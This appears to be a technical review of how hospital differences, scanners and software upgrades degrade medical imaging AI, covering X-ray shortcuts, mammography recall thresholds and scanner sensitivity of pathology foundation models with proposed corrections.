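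The traces a hospital leaves in its images are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the machine was correlated with the disease.

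To test how much the networks relied on such traces, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on pooled test images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
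| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

With equal rates, the networks did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled images. With the most unequal rates, they scored 26 points lower in Indiana than on the pooled images. The training images came from the same two hospitals each time, so the difference between their machines and Indiana's cannot explain why the gap grew. The score on the pooled images rose by 16 points and the Indiana score fell by 9, though the Indiana scores are uncertain because there were few cases.

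The hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, who were often too unstable to be moved, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from the written reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. This rule was looser than those used for the other two hospitals, which changes P(Y|X). The losses of 5.5 and 8.5 points therefore include every difference between the hospitals, and only an unknown part of them is due to covariate shift.

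### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of training set these groups had used. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a repository of 112,120 NIH images, and those with it came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore separated the infected patients from the others perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs.

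The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on the Valencian images, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, and it too did badly on the other dataset. That network could still have learned shortcuts, because the images without COVID-19 came from one hospital and those with it from several, at different times.

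To check whether the network relied on the left-right markers, the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient. The researchers then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the infected patient's odds as much, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more.

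In the training data, an NIH-style marker meant that the patient did not have COVID-19, but in a new hospital the marker's style is unrelated to the disease. For images where the lungs alone don't settle the diagnosis, P(Y|X) therefore differs between the training data and the new hospital, so this is not covariate shift.

DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the labels might explain the loss instead. Images chosen for scientific papers probably show clear signs of the disease, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the loss remained when they counted Valencian patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also warn that good results at a second hospital do not rule out shortcuts. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either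 is related to the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies on it will also perform well at the second.

### Separating the machine from the hospital

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, used chest X-rays from two hospitals in northern Spain. They trained a network on 300 images from a Fujifilm machine in the first hospital, then tested it on 94 images from that machine and 94 from each of three machines in the second. They kept the share of images showing COVID-19 at half in every set, and three radiologists labelled all the images by the same criteria.

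The AUC was 9.8 points lower on images from the same Fujifilm model in the second hospital than in the first. It was 18.9 points lower on images from a Carestream machine, which processes images differently, and 33.5 points lower on images from a General Electric (GE) machine, where the network did no better than guessing.

The researchers attribute the last step mainly to the GE machine's response function, which converts the radiation that reaches the detector into pixel values. Tissue weakens an X-ray beam exponentially with its thickness t:

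I = I₀ e^(−μt)

Here I₀ is the strength of the beam before it enters the body, and μ depends on the tissue and the beam's energy. Suppose every 4 cm of tissue halves the beam. On a machine with a linear response, like the GE, the first 4 cm might lower a reading from 1,000 to 500, but the fourth would lower it only from 125 to 62.5. The Fujifilm and Carestream machines have a logarithmic response, so each 4 cm changes the pixel value by the same amount. Rescaling pixel values to between 0 and 1, as the researchers did, does not remove this difference. Developers who know both response functions could convert one kind of image into the other, apart from rounding errors.

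The three steps do not completely separate the causes. The GE machine also processed its images differently, and each machine had its own patients. Two machines of the same model can run different software or settings, so even the first 9.8 points may include a device effect. The sizes of the losses are also uncertain because each test used 94 images.

Including a second make of machine in this small training set lowered performance on the first hospital's Fujifilm images. A network trained on 300 Fujifilm images from both hospitals had an AUC 5.2 points higher on those test images than a network trained on 300 images that included 98 from the GE machine.

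In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues tried to work out how much of a network's drop in performance on MRI scans came from the scanner and how much from the people who label the images. They used brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, on which seven annotators had outlined the damaged areas. They used the Dice score to measure how well a network's outlines matched an annotator's. The score is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two outlined areas.

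When two things change at once, the combined loss often differs from the sum of their separate losses. In a hypothetical case, a new scanner alone lowers the score by 4 points, a new annotator alone by 6, and both together by 12. The scanner accounts for 4 of the 12 points if it changes first and 12 − 6 = 6 if it changes second. Gordaliza and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages each change's contribution over the possible orders. In this example, the scanner's share is 5 points and the annotator's is 7.

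When the researchers trained a network on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's, they attributed 7.4 points of the loss on average to annotation and 1.6 to acquisition. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, they attributed 6.5 points to acquisition and 2.6 to annotation. This pattern is expected, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations between 5.8 and 9.1 points. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two causes, for instance because the annotators may have labelled different cases.

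The method is also weak with new scanners because it relies on training images that resemble those from the new centre, and there may be no such images. The researchers give these images more weight to estimate the loss due to the scanner, since nobody has scans in which only the scanner changed. They propose to check the method on artificial data for which they know the true shares.

### A software upgrade in breast screening

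A software upgrade is a cleaner test because the machine and the hospital stay the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade after which an AI reader recalled about four times as many women for further tests, although the change in the images was "hardly visible to the human eye". The original figures, from NHS Grampian's screening service in Scotland, show an increase closer to threefold.

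Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. Mia's AUC was 95%, but at this threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

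Kheiron then used some of the Scottish data to set a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% on the machines' old software and 23.8% to 38.6% on the new version. Four of the five machines received the upgrade, at different times, and Mia's recalls rose on each machine when it was upgraded. A change in the women screened would not produce this pattern. Mia did not change during the study, and the monthly recall rate for the first radiologist to read each examination was 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

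Kheiron finally set one threshold for each version, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. A score of 0.35 would therefore lead to a recall before the upgrade but not after it. The next table compares the results on the 45,444 examinations, with 303 cancers, that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
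| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First radiologist | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls and missed 21 more cancers. The recall rate was still 13.0%, more than twice the radiologist's rate, although Mackenzie and colleagues write that it returned to normal levels. With the new thresholds, Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers the radiologists had missed and who were diagnosed before their next screening.

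Setting the thresholds required many examinations with known outcomes. Kheiron received 16,204, including those of 200 women with cancer, and then images of 35 more cancers from after the upgrade because the first set had too few. Screening in Grampian found about 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so a service would need over 4,000 new examinations to collect 35. Unsupervised prediction alignment matches the new scores to the old ones without needing known outcomes.

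It is unclear which software change caused the jump. The Scottish image files recorded a move from version 1.7 to version 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues name version 1.10.0.412. The notes for that version list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick and an optional change to how the breast's edge looks.

Such differences between machines are common in Britain. Mackenzie and colleagues asked hospital physicists for the settings stored with their routine test images and received data on 498 mammography machines, from January 2023 to February 2024. The machines were of seven models, and between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software were in use for each model. The 43 machines of one Siemens model used ten different image-processing settings. Five screening centres had Fujifilm machines, and each processed its images differently.

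The dose also varied, with only about a third of the Siemens machines using the standard dose. Eight used 150% of it, and that increase lowers random noise relative to the signal by about 18%. Mackenzie and colleagues followed a separate set of 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time.

The audit recorded settings without running any AI software, so many of these differences may be harmless. But an AI product tested at one British centre will receive images made with settings it was not tested on at others. Mackenzie and colleagues also note that hospitals cannot always reverse an upgrade that causes problems.

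### Marketed products on different mammography machines

In Scotland the new images raised the scores. New images can also lower scores, as Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran ProFound AI 3.1, a commercial program that scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 past mammograms from three models of mammography machine. They first chose a single threshold of 23 for all the machines because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They then chose a separate threshold for each machine model in the same way.

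| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity with the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity with the separate threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity with the separate threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

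Images from Philips machines scored about ten points lower on average than the others, even after Blum and colleagues adjusted for the women's age, breast density, family history and other characteristics. An executive at iCAD, which makes the program, told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the low scores.

The separate thresholds reduced the share of women whom the program flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the number of cancers it flagged rose from 109 to 111. On the Philips machines, though, it still flagged only 27 of 35 cancers, while two radiologists working together had found 33. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the software on some machines.

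The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the scores shifted. With 35 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the program's sensitivity on Philips images runs from 60% to 90%, which overlaps the intervals for the other machines. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because the data include only cancers that they found or that another doctor diagnosed within a year. The Philips threshold produced fewer false alarms than the others, so a lower threshold might have caught more cancers while keeping false alarms acceptable. However, the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new women.

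Scores that are too low may also be harder to notice than scores that are too high. Staff will notice the extra work if an upgrade triples the number of recalls. But if the program gives cancers low scores, the error may go unnoticed until the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

Other evaluations are more favourable. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated screening with an AI program in place of one of the two radiologists, using 275,900 mammograms from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines. The manufacturers' images differ visibly; Hologic's emphasise sharp features the most and Siemens's the least. The paper concludes that the program could maintain or improve the standard of care across different equipment and countries. Ng works for Kheiron, which has a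 commercial interest in the result.

This is consistent with the Scottish result. Kheiron had already trained and tested Mia on images from all four manufacturers, but had earlier calibrated it using an older Hologic model than the one in Grampian. Good results on a manufacturer's machines therefore do not guarantee good results on its next model or software version.

Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when it moved from past images to live screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared in the following 39 months, while the first radiologist detected 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. When the researchers ran it alongside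 normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect the women's care, they found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the threshold. Differences in the machines, the women screened or both could have caused the shift.

### The same patients with old and new ultrasound software

*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements of the same 385 patients from two versions of an ultrasound machine's software, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison. The technique, shear wave elastography, measures how fast a wave travels through a lump in the breast. The wave travels faster in stiff tissue, and malignant lumps tend to be stiffer. The models used these speeds and facts such as the patient's age, rather than the images themselves.

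The new software can measure a wider range of speeds, and the average first measurement in the same lumps rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. Cai and colleagues had trained their models on 1,288 other patients, all measured with the old software. With the new software, the AUC rose from 90.2% to 94.1% for a logistic regression and from 87.2% to 93.4% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It fell from 89.4% to 84.7% for a third model, MARS.

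A change of device can therefore improve a model's results if the new measurements contain more information about the disease, but this also depends on the model. If a logistic regression's predicted probability of cancer rises with speed, it will continue to rise at speeds above those in the training data. MARS joins straight segments, like a ReLU network with one input, and its last segment may slope the wrong way. This could explain its worse results, but the researchers did not test it.

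Even the models with higher AUCs may need new thresholds, because an increase of over 60% in the average speed could also raise the predicted risk for many healthy patients.

### Retraining one stage for a new retinal scanner

When a new scanner changes the images too much for a new threshold to help, developers may be able to retrain only part of the model. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) did this in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. Their system recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist, based on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected light to show the retina's layers in three dimensions.

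The system has two stages. The first network, the segmentation stage, labels each point of the scan with a tissue type, such as a retinal layer or a pocket of fluid. The second network receives only this tissue map and recommends a referral.

The system's recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of scans from the type of device used in training, but for 46.6% (54 of 116 patients) with a second type of device. The researchers then retrained the first network with additional scans from the second device, on which people had marked the tissues by hand, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate on the second device fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients).

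This worked because a correct map of the retina's tissues is the same for both devices, even though their scans differ in brightness, noise and texture. The map is an estimate of Z, the patient's anatomy, and a new scanner does not change how anatomy relates to the need for treatment. A network that predicts the referral directly from the scan has no such map, so its developers would have to collect scans with known referrals from the new device.

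The design requires skilled people to mark tissues by hand, and its second network cannot use any sign of disease that the map leaves out.

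## Changing the slide scanner in pathology

Pathologists can scan one glass slide on several scanners, which avoids the main difficulty of the hospital studies. The patient, tissue and stain stay the same, as does any label from a laboratory test, so the differences between the images come from the scanners, apart from small variation between repeat scans on one machine. This isolates the acquisition shift, though P(Y|X) can still change with the scanner, as in the earlier example of scanners A and B.

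### Separating the scanner from the laboratory

An earlier benchmark, Camelyon17-WILDS from 2021, compares hospitals rather than scanners. It contains small images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Developers train a tumour detector on images from three hospitals, use a fourth to choose settings and test on the fifth. The hospitals stain their own slides and treat different patients, so the scanner may explain little of any loss of accuracy at the fifth.

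In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) studied how the scanner affects the detection of dividing cells, using images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. Detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of dividing cells that the detector finds. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. A measure of the difference between two sets of images did not predict these losses.

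Training on more scanners does not always remove the problem. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), networks trained on several scanners to outline tumours still did better on some scanners than on others. They all did worst on the same scanner, even though every training set included its images. Images from some scanners may be less suited to a task.

The PLISM dataset lets researchers study the effects of scanner and stain separately. It contains consecutive slices of tissue from 46 organs, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 versions (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*). Different scans of one slice show the same cells, but comparing two stains requires neighbouring slices, whose tissue differs slightly. Another dataset, SCORPION, has 480 regions of tissue, each scanned on five machines.

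### Frozen features and a small classifier

A scan of a whole slide is too large for most networks, so software cuts it into tiles, often 224 pixels wide. A pathology foundation model turns each tile into a list of numbers, called its features. The list has 768 entries for Phikon and 2,560 for Virchow2. Developers usually freeze the foundation model, meaning they don't change its weights, and train only a small classifier on the features. If the label applies to a whole slide, they first combine the features of its tiles, for instance by averaging them.

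Training a classifier on a foundation model's features takes far fewer labelled slides than training a whole network, but any trace of the scanner in those features also reaches the classifier. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain these traces in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. Foundation models learn from unlabelled images by capturing any recurring structure, and the look of a stain or scanner recurs as reliably as the look of a tumour.

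### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether tissue or the medical centre does more to determine which tiles have similar features. They collected 2,000 tiles of five cancer types from five centres, with 100 tiles for each of the 20 combinations available. For every tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar features, using the angle between the lists of numbers. They then counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. Their robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

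R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all tiles, j runs over the 50 neighbours of each tile, y is the cancer type and c is the centre. The indicator 1(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If tiles have on average 30 neighbours of their own cancer type and 40 from their own centre, the index is 0.75.

Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h had 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74. The index has to be read together with a model's accuracy. In this collection, a random pair of tiles is as likely to share a cancer type as a centre, so features that contained no information would also score about 1.

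A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre of 99.3% of tiles and the cancer type of 83.0%. For Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. Models that did well on cancer type tended to do well on the centre too, and de Jong and colleagues ask whether accuracy on cancer type depends partly on information about the centre. It could, because not every centre supplied every cancer type. The Greater Poland Cancer Center, for example, supplied no tiles of liver or lung cancer, so identifying a tile as coming from there rules out both.

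The researchers also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied tiles, and looked at the neighbours of the wrong type that led to each error. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Logistic regression tended to fail on the same tiles, even though it can weigh the features individually.

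"Centre" here covers the scanner, the stain and the patients. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) found that a model's features can identify even the individual slide. They tested seven foundation models on nine slides of prostate tissue from nine patients at one institution. The features identified which slide a tile came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, against 11% by chance.

### PathoROB and its limits

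Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work into a public benchmark called PathoROB, with 28 kinds of tissue from 34 centres. Its version of the index leaves out neighbours that share both the tissue type and the centre, since they don't show which of the two mattered:

R = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type from another centre, and OS is the number with another tissue type from the same centre. Suppose 25 of a tile's 50 neighbours share both tissue type and centre, 5 share only the tissue type, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The original index is 30/40, or 0.75, and the new index is 5/20, or 0.25. The new index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that tissue type and centre have equally strong influence, as a value of 1 did in the original index.

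The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports deficits in all 20 models tested. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and those trained on more data tended to score higher. Correcting both the stain in the images and the differences between centres in the features did not fully remove the loss of performance across centres.

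Grisi and colleagues computed the index for 20 models on PathoROB's lymph-node images, which come from the Camelyon hospitals. Virchow2 scored 0.806, UNI2-h 0.515, UNI 0.108 and Hibou-L 0.013. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier on Hibou-L's features distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for Virchow2. Each tile could have neighbours from its own hospital, so the classifier did not have to work across hospitals. A low index is therefore a reason for concern about a model's performance at new hospitals, but a poor guide to its performance at known ones.

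The index also had a weakness on these images. It used only the 11 nearest neighbours, and most of those shared both the tissue type and the hospital. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of the tiles contributed to the score, so the models' scores were based on different tiles.

Their alternative, CRoMa, scores each tile by comparing its average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue type from other hospitals with its average distance to the five nearest tiles of the other type from its own hospital. The tiles of the same tissue type were no closer than those of the other type for 13% of tiles with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L. Models with better scores lost less accuracy when a classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut, so such measures are somewhat related to prediction accuracy.

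### One slide, several scanners

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six machines from five manufacturers. They trained classifiers on 1,144 public slides to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene from the image, and tested them on 224 of the specimens. The labels came from laboratory tests.

Disagreement between scanners is the standard deviation of the classifier's scores for one specimen across all six scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean and averaged over specimens. It was lowest for H-Optimus-0, at 0.324, followed by Phikon at 0.389, UNI at 0.401, Virchow at 0.443 and Prov-GigaPath at 0.450. H-Optimus-0 also had the highest AUC, 82.1%, while the other four had between 73.3% and 74.4%.

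It is hard to tell from this measure how many diagnoses would be wrong. The scores are log-odds, which are close to 0 when the classifier is unsure, so the same difference between scanners produces a larger disagreement in those cases. A difference of 0.2 gives a disagreement of 0.5 when the scores are 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.02 when they are 4.9 and 5.1.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) also scanned the same slides on several devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that, in their study, the AUC stayed largely stable while calibration changed with the scanner. Neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted how robust a model was.

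### Blood cells from four datasets

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) found much larger losses with images of white blood cells. They trained small classifiers on the frozen features of 15 networks to recognise five types of cell. All the training images came from Acevedo, and the test images came from Acevedo and three other datasets. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the five types, for five of the networks.

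| Network | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

DinoBloom-L, a foundation model for blood cells, was the best of the 15 models on Acevedo but came tenth on MLL23, behind DINOv2-B, which learned from general photographs. DinoBloom-L's pre-training had included images from all three of the other datasets, so having seen unlabelled images from a device did not prevent this drop in rank.

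The classifiers also remained confident when they were wrong. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy rose from 0.4 to 35 percentage points. Rescaling the scores to fit Acevedo's labels reduced the gap only to 32 points, because the classifiers were already well calibrated on Acevedo. Rescaling with labels from the new dataset reduced it to 7 points.

These losses are not due to the scanner alone. The datasets differ in their laboratories, stains and equipment, and no slide was imaged on more than one device for this comparison. Raabin's images, for example, came from a smartphone attached to a microscope. However, artificial changes to the stain did not reproduce the losses, and the clearest measured change was in the average value of each feature.

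### Subtracting a scanner's offset

A change in the averages is what we would expect if a new scanner added the same offset to the features of every tile:

z_B = z_A + δ

Here z_A and z_B are the features of one tile on scanners A and B. A linear classifier multiplies the features by its weights w, so the offset δ would add the same amount, w · δ, to every score. The AUC would stay the same but the predicted probabilities would become wrong, as with scanner B. Thiringer and colleagues found this pattern.

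Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0's features for 225 tiles from the PLISM dataset, with the same stain on each of the seven scanners. Each scanner's points formed a cloud of similar shape but in a different position. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the features, so it cannot show that the offset between scanners is exactly constant.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, measured how much of the difference between scanners an offset explains. For each region in SCORPION, they calculated the distance between its features on a reference scanner and its features on each of the four other scanners. They then applied several corrections fitted on other slides. In the table, a scanner is "known" if the fitting data included it and "new" otherwise. For a new scanner, they subtracted the average offset of the known scanners.

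| Model and scanner | No correction | Subtracting the mean offset | Linear map | One-slide calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M, known | 18.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Prost40M, new | 18.7 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| DistillPath, known | 17.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| DistillPath, new | 17.6 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 14.7 |

Subtracting a known scanner's offset shortened the distance by 39% for Prost40M, from 18.7 to 11.3, and by 21% for DistillPath. The offset and the remaining differences combine roughly like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so we can estimate Prost40M's offset as √(18.7² − 11.3²), or about 15, which is larger than the 11.3 that remained. DistillPath's offset was about 11, smaller than the 13.8 that remained. A constant offset is therefore a substantial part of the scanner's effect but not all of it. With a new scanner, subtraction shortened the distance by only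 15% and 10%, so offsets differ between scanners.

The linear map, which multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant, did best for Prost40M. On a new scanner, though, it made the distance noticeably worse for 20% of the regions, compared with 3% for one-slide calibration.

One-slide calibration estimates the offset from a single scan of the slide, and the hospital does not need to know which scanner it has. To correct one of the ten regions on a SCORPION slide, the method compares each of the other nine with similar-looking tissue from the reference scanner and takes the median difference. A formula fitted on paired scans then predicts the region's offset from this median, and the method subtracts that offset.

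When Hou and Huang replaced the nine regions with regions from another slide on the same scanner, most of the benefit remained. Using the same slide accounted for only 6% to 9% of it, so slides from the same scanner share most of the correctable shift.

A shorter distance does not show that diagnoses improve, because a correction could also remove information about the tissue. The researchers tried to set up a test on grading prostate biopsies, but they had at most six suitable patients for training, fewer than the minimum of ten they had set.

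### When the mix of cells changes too

Subtraction is riskier if a laboratory has no paired scans and estimates the offset from whatever images arrive. Suppose a feature averages 10 for neutrophils and 0 for lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell, and the training set has equal numbers of each, so its average is 5. A new scanner adds 2 to every value. If 80% of the new cells are neutrophils, their average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. The laboratory would estimate an offset of 5 instead of 2, because it would attribute the change in the mix of cells to the scanner.

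Sharma and Tapadiva found this problem in their data. Rescaling the features using the average and spread of the new images helped when the mix of cells was balanced, but lowered the F1 score by 0.07 when the mix was typical of real blood. They then averaged the features separately for each cell type predicted by the classifier and gave each type equal weight. In the example, this gives (12 + 2)/2 = 7 and the correct offset of 2.

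This version raised the average F1 score in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix tested, by 0.059 overall. Correcting only the averages raised it by 0.053. The method relies on the classifier's predictions, which may be wrong, and it achieved 61% of the improvement possible with the true labels.

### Why a correction at the end falls short

Changing the scanner changes the pixels, and the effect passes through every layer of the network. A shift that starts out the same for every tile may differ between tiles in later layers. For example, a ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs. If a new scanner adds 2 to the ReLU's input, the output rises from 5 to 7 for a tile whose input was 5, but stays at 0 for a tile whose input was −5. Subtracting the average shift of 1 leaves the first output 1 too high and the second 1 too low. Retraining the earlier layers can reduce the scanner's effect before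 it comes to depend on the tile's content.

Filiot and colleagues looked for the layer at which a network's features stop depending on the scanner. For a tile from one SCORPION scanner, they searched for the same piece of tissue in images from the others, using features from different depths of H-Optimus-0. With the original network, the search was reliable only with features from the last few blocks of layers. After fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing network, the search reached the same quality about eight blocks earlier. At the final block, the score for ranking correct matches at the top rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

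They infer that correcting the finished features can remove only part of the shift. This is plausible and consistent with Hou and Huang's remaining distances, but neither study compared subtraction with fine-tuning on the same task.

### Pulling scans of the same tissue together

Paired scans can also serve as training data. In contrastive training, a network learns to give similar features to matching images and different features to other images. Here, the matching images are scans of the same tissue made on two different scanners.

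Carloni and colleagues applied this idea in a method called ScanGen. They kept the foundation model frozen and placed a small network between it and the classifier. While they trained both on the mutation labels, they also minimised

(1 − α) d(A₁, A₂)² + α max(0, r − d(A₁, B₁))²

A₁ and A₂ are the small network's outputs for specimen A on scanners 1 and 2, and B₁ is its output for another specimen on scanner 1. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two outputs. The first term reduces the distance between outputs for the same specimen on different scanners. The second increases the distance between outputs for different specimens until it is at least r. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by giving every slide the same output. The weight α balances the two terms.

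This part of the training used 54 specimens. The next table shows the results on the 224 test specimens, with the same measure of disagreement as before.

| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with ScanGen | Disagreement without | Disagreement with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 73.8% | 76.8% | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 74.4% | 75.8% | 0.443 | 0.206 |
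| Prov-GigaPath | 73.6% | 77.0% | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Disagreement fell for every model, by 8% to 69%, without lowering the AUC. But the AUC increases of 1 to 3 points are small for a test set of this size, and the AUC fell from 83.4% to 82.8% with one other way of combining tiles.

The paired training scans came from the same six scanners as the test images. Training on scans from only three of them still reduced disagreement across all six by 27%. The choice of scanners mattered, and the pair that appeared most often in the worst combinations was two Leica models.

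### Fine-tuning the foundation model itself

ScanGen's small network serves one task, so a laboratory would have to train another for each new task. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, instead adapts the foundation model itself and needs no labels. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds small sets of trainable weights throughout the model, which total less than 5% of its size.

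The training images come from PLISM. At each step, the program picks two combinations of scanner and stain and the same 900 locations in both. For each tile in the first version, the model has to find its counterpart among the 900 tiles of the second. Apart from some extra weights for similar tissues, the loss for tile i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between tile i in the first version and tile j in the second, and τ is 0.07. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.80 and a wrong tile has 0.66, the correct one counts e² times as much, or about 7.4 times. All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so the model cannot find the match by recognising the device.

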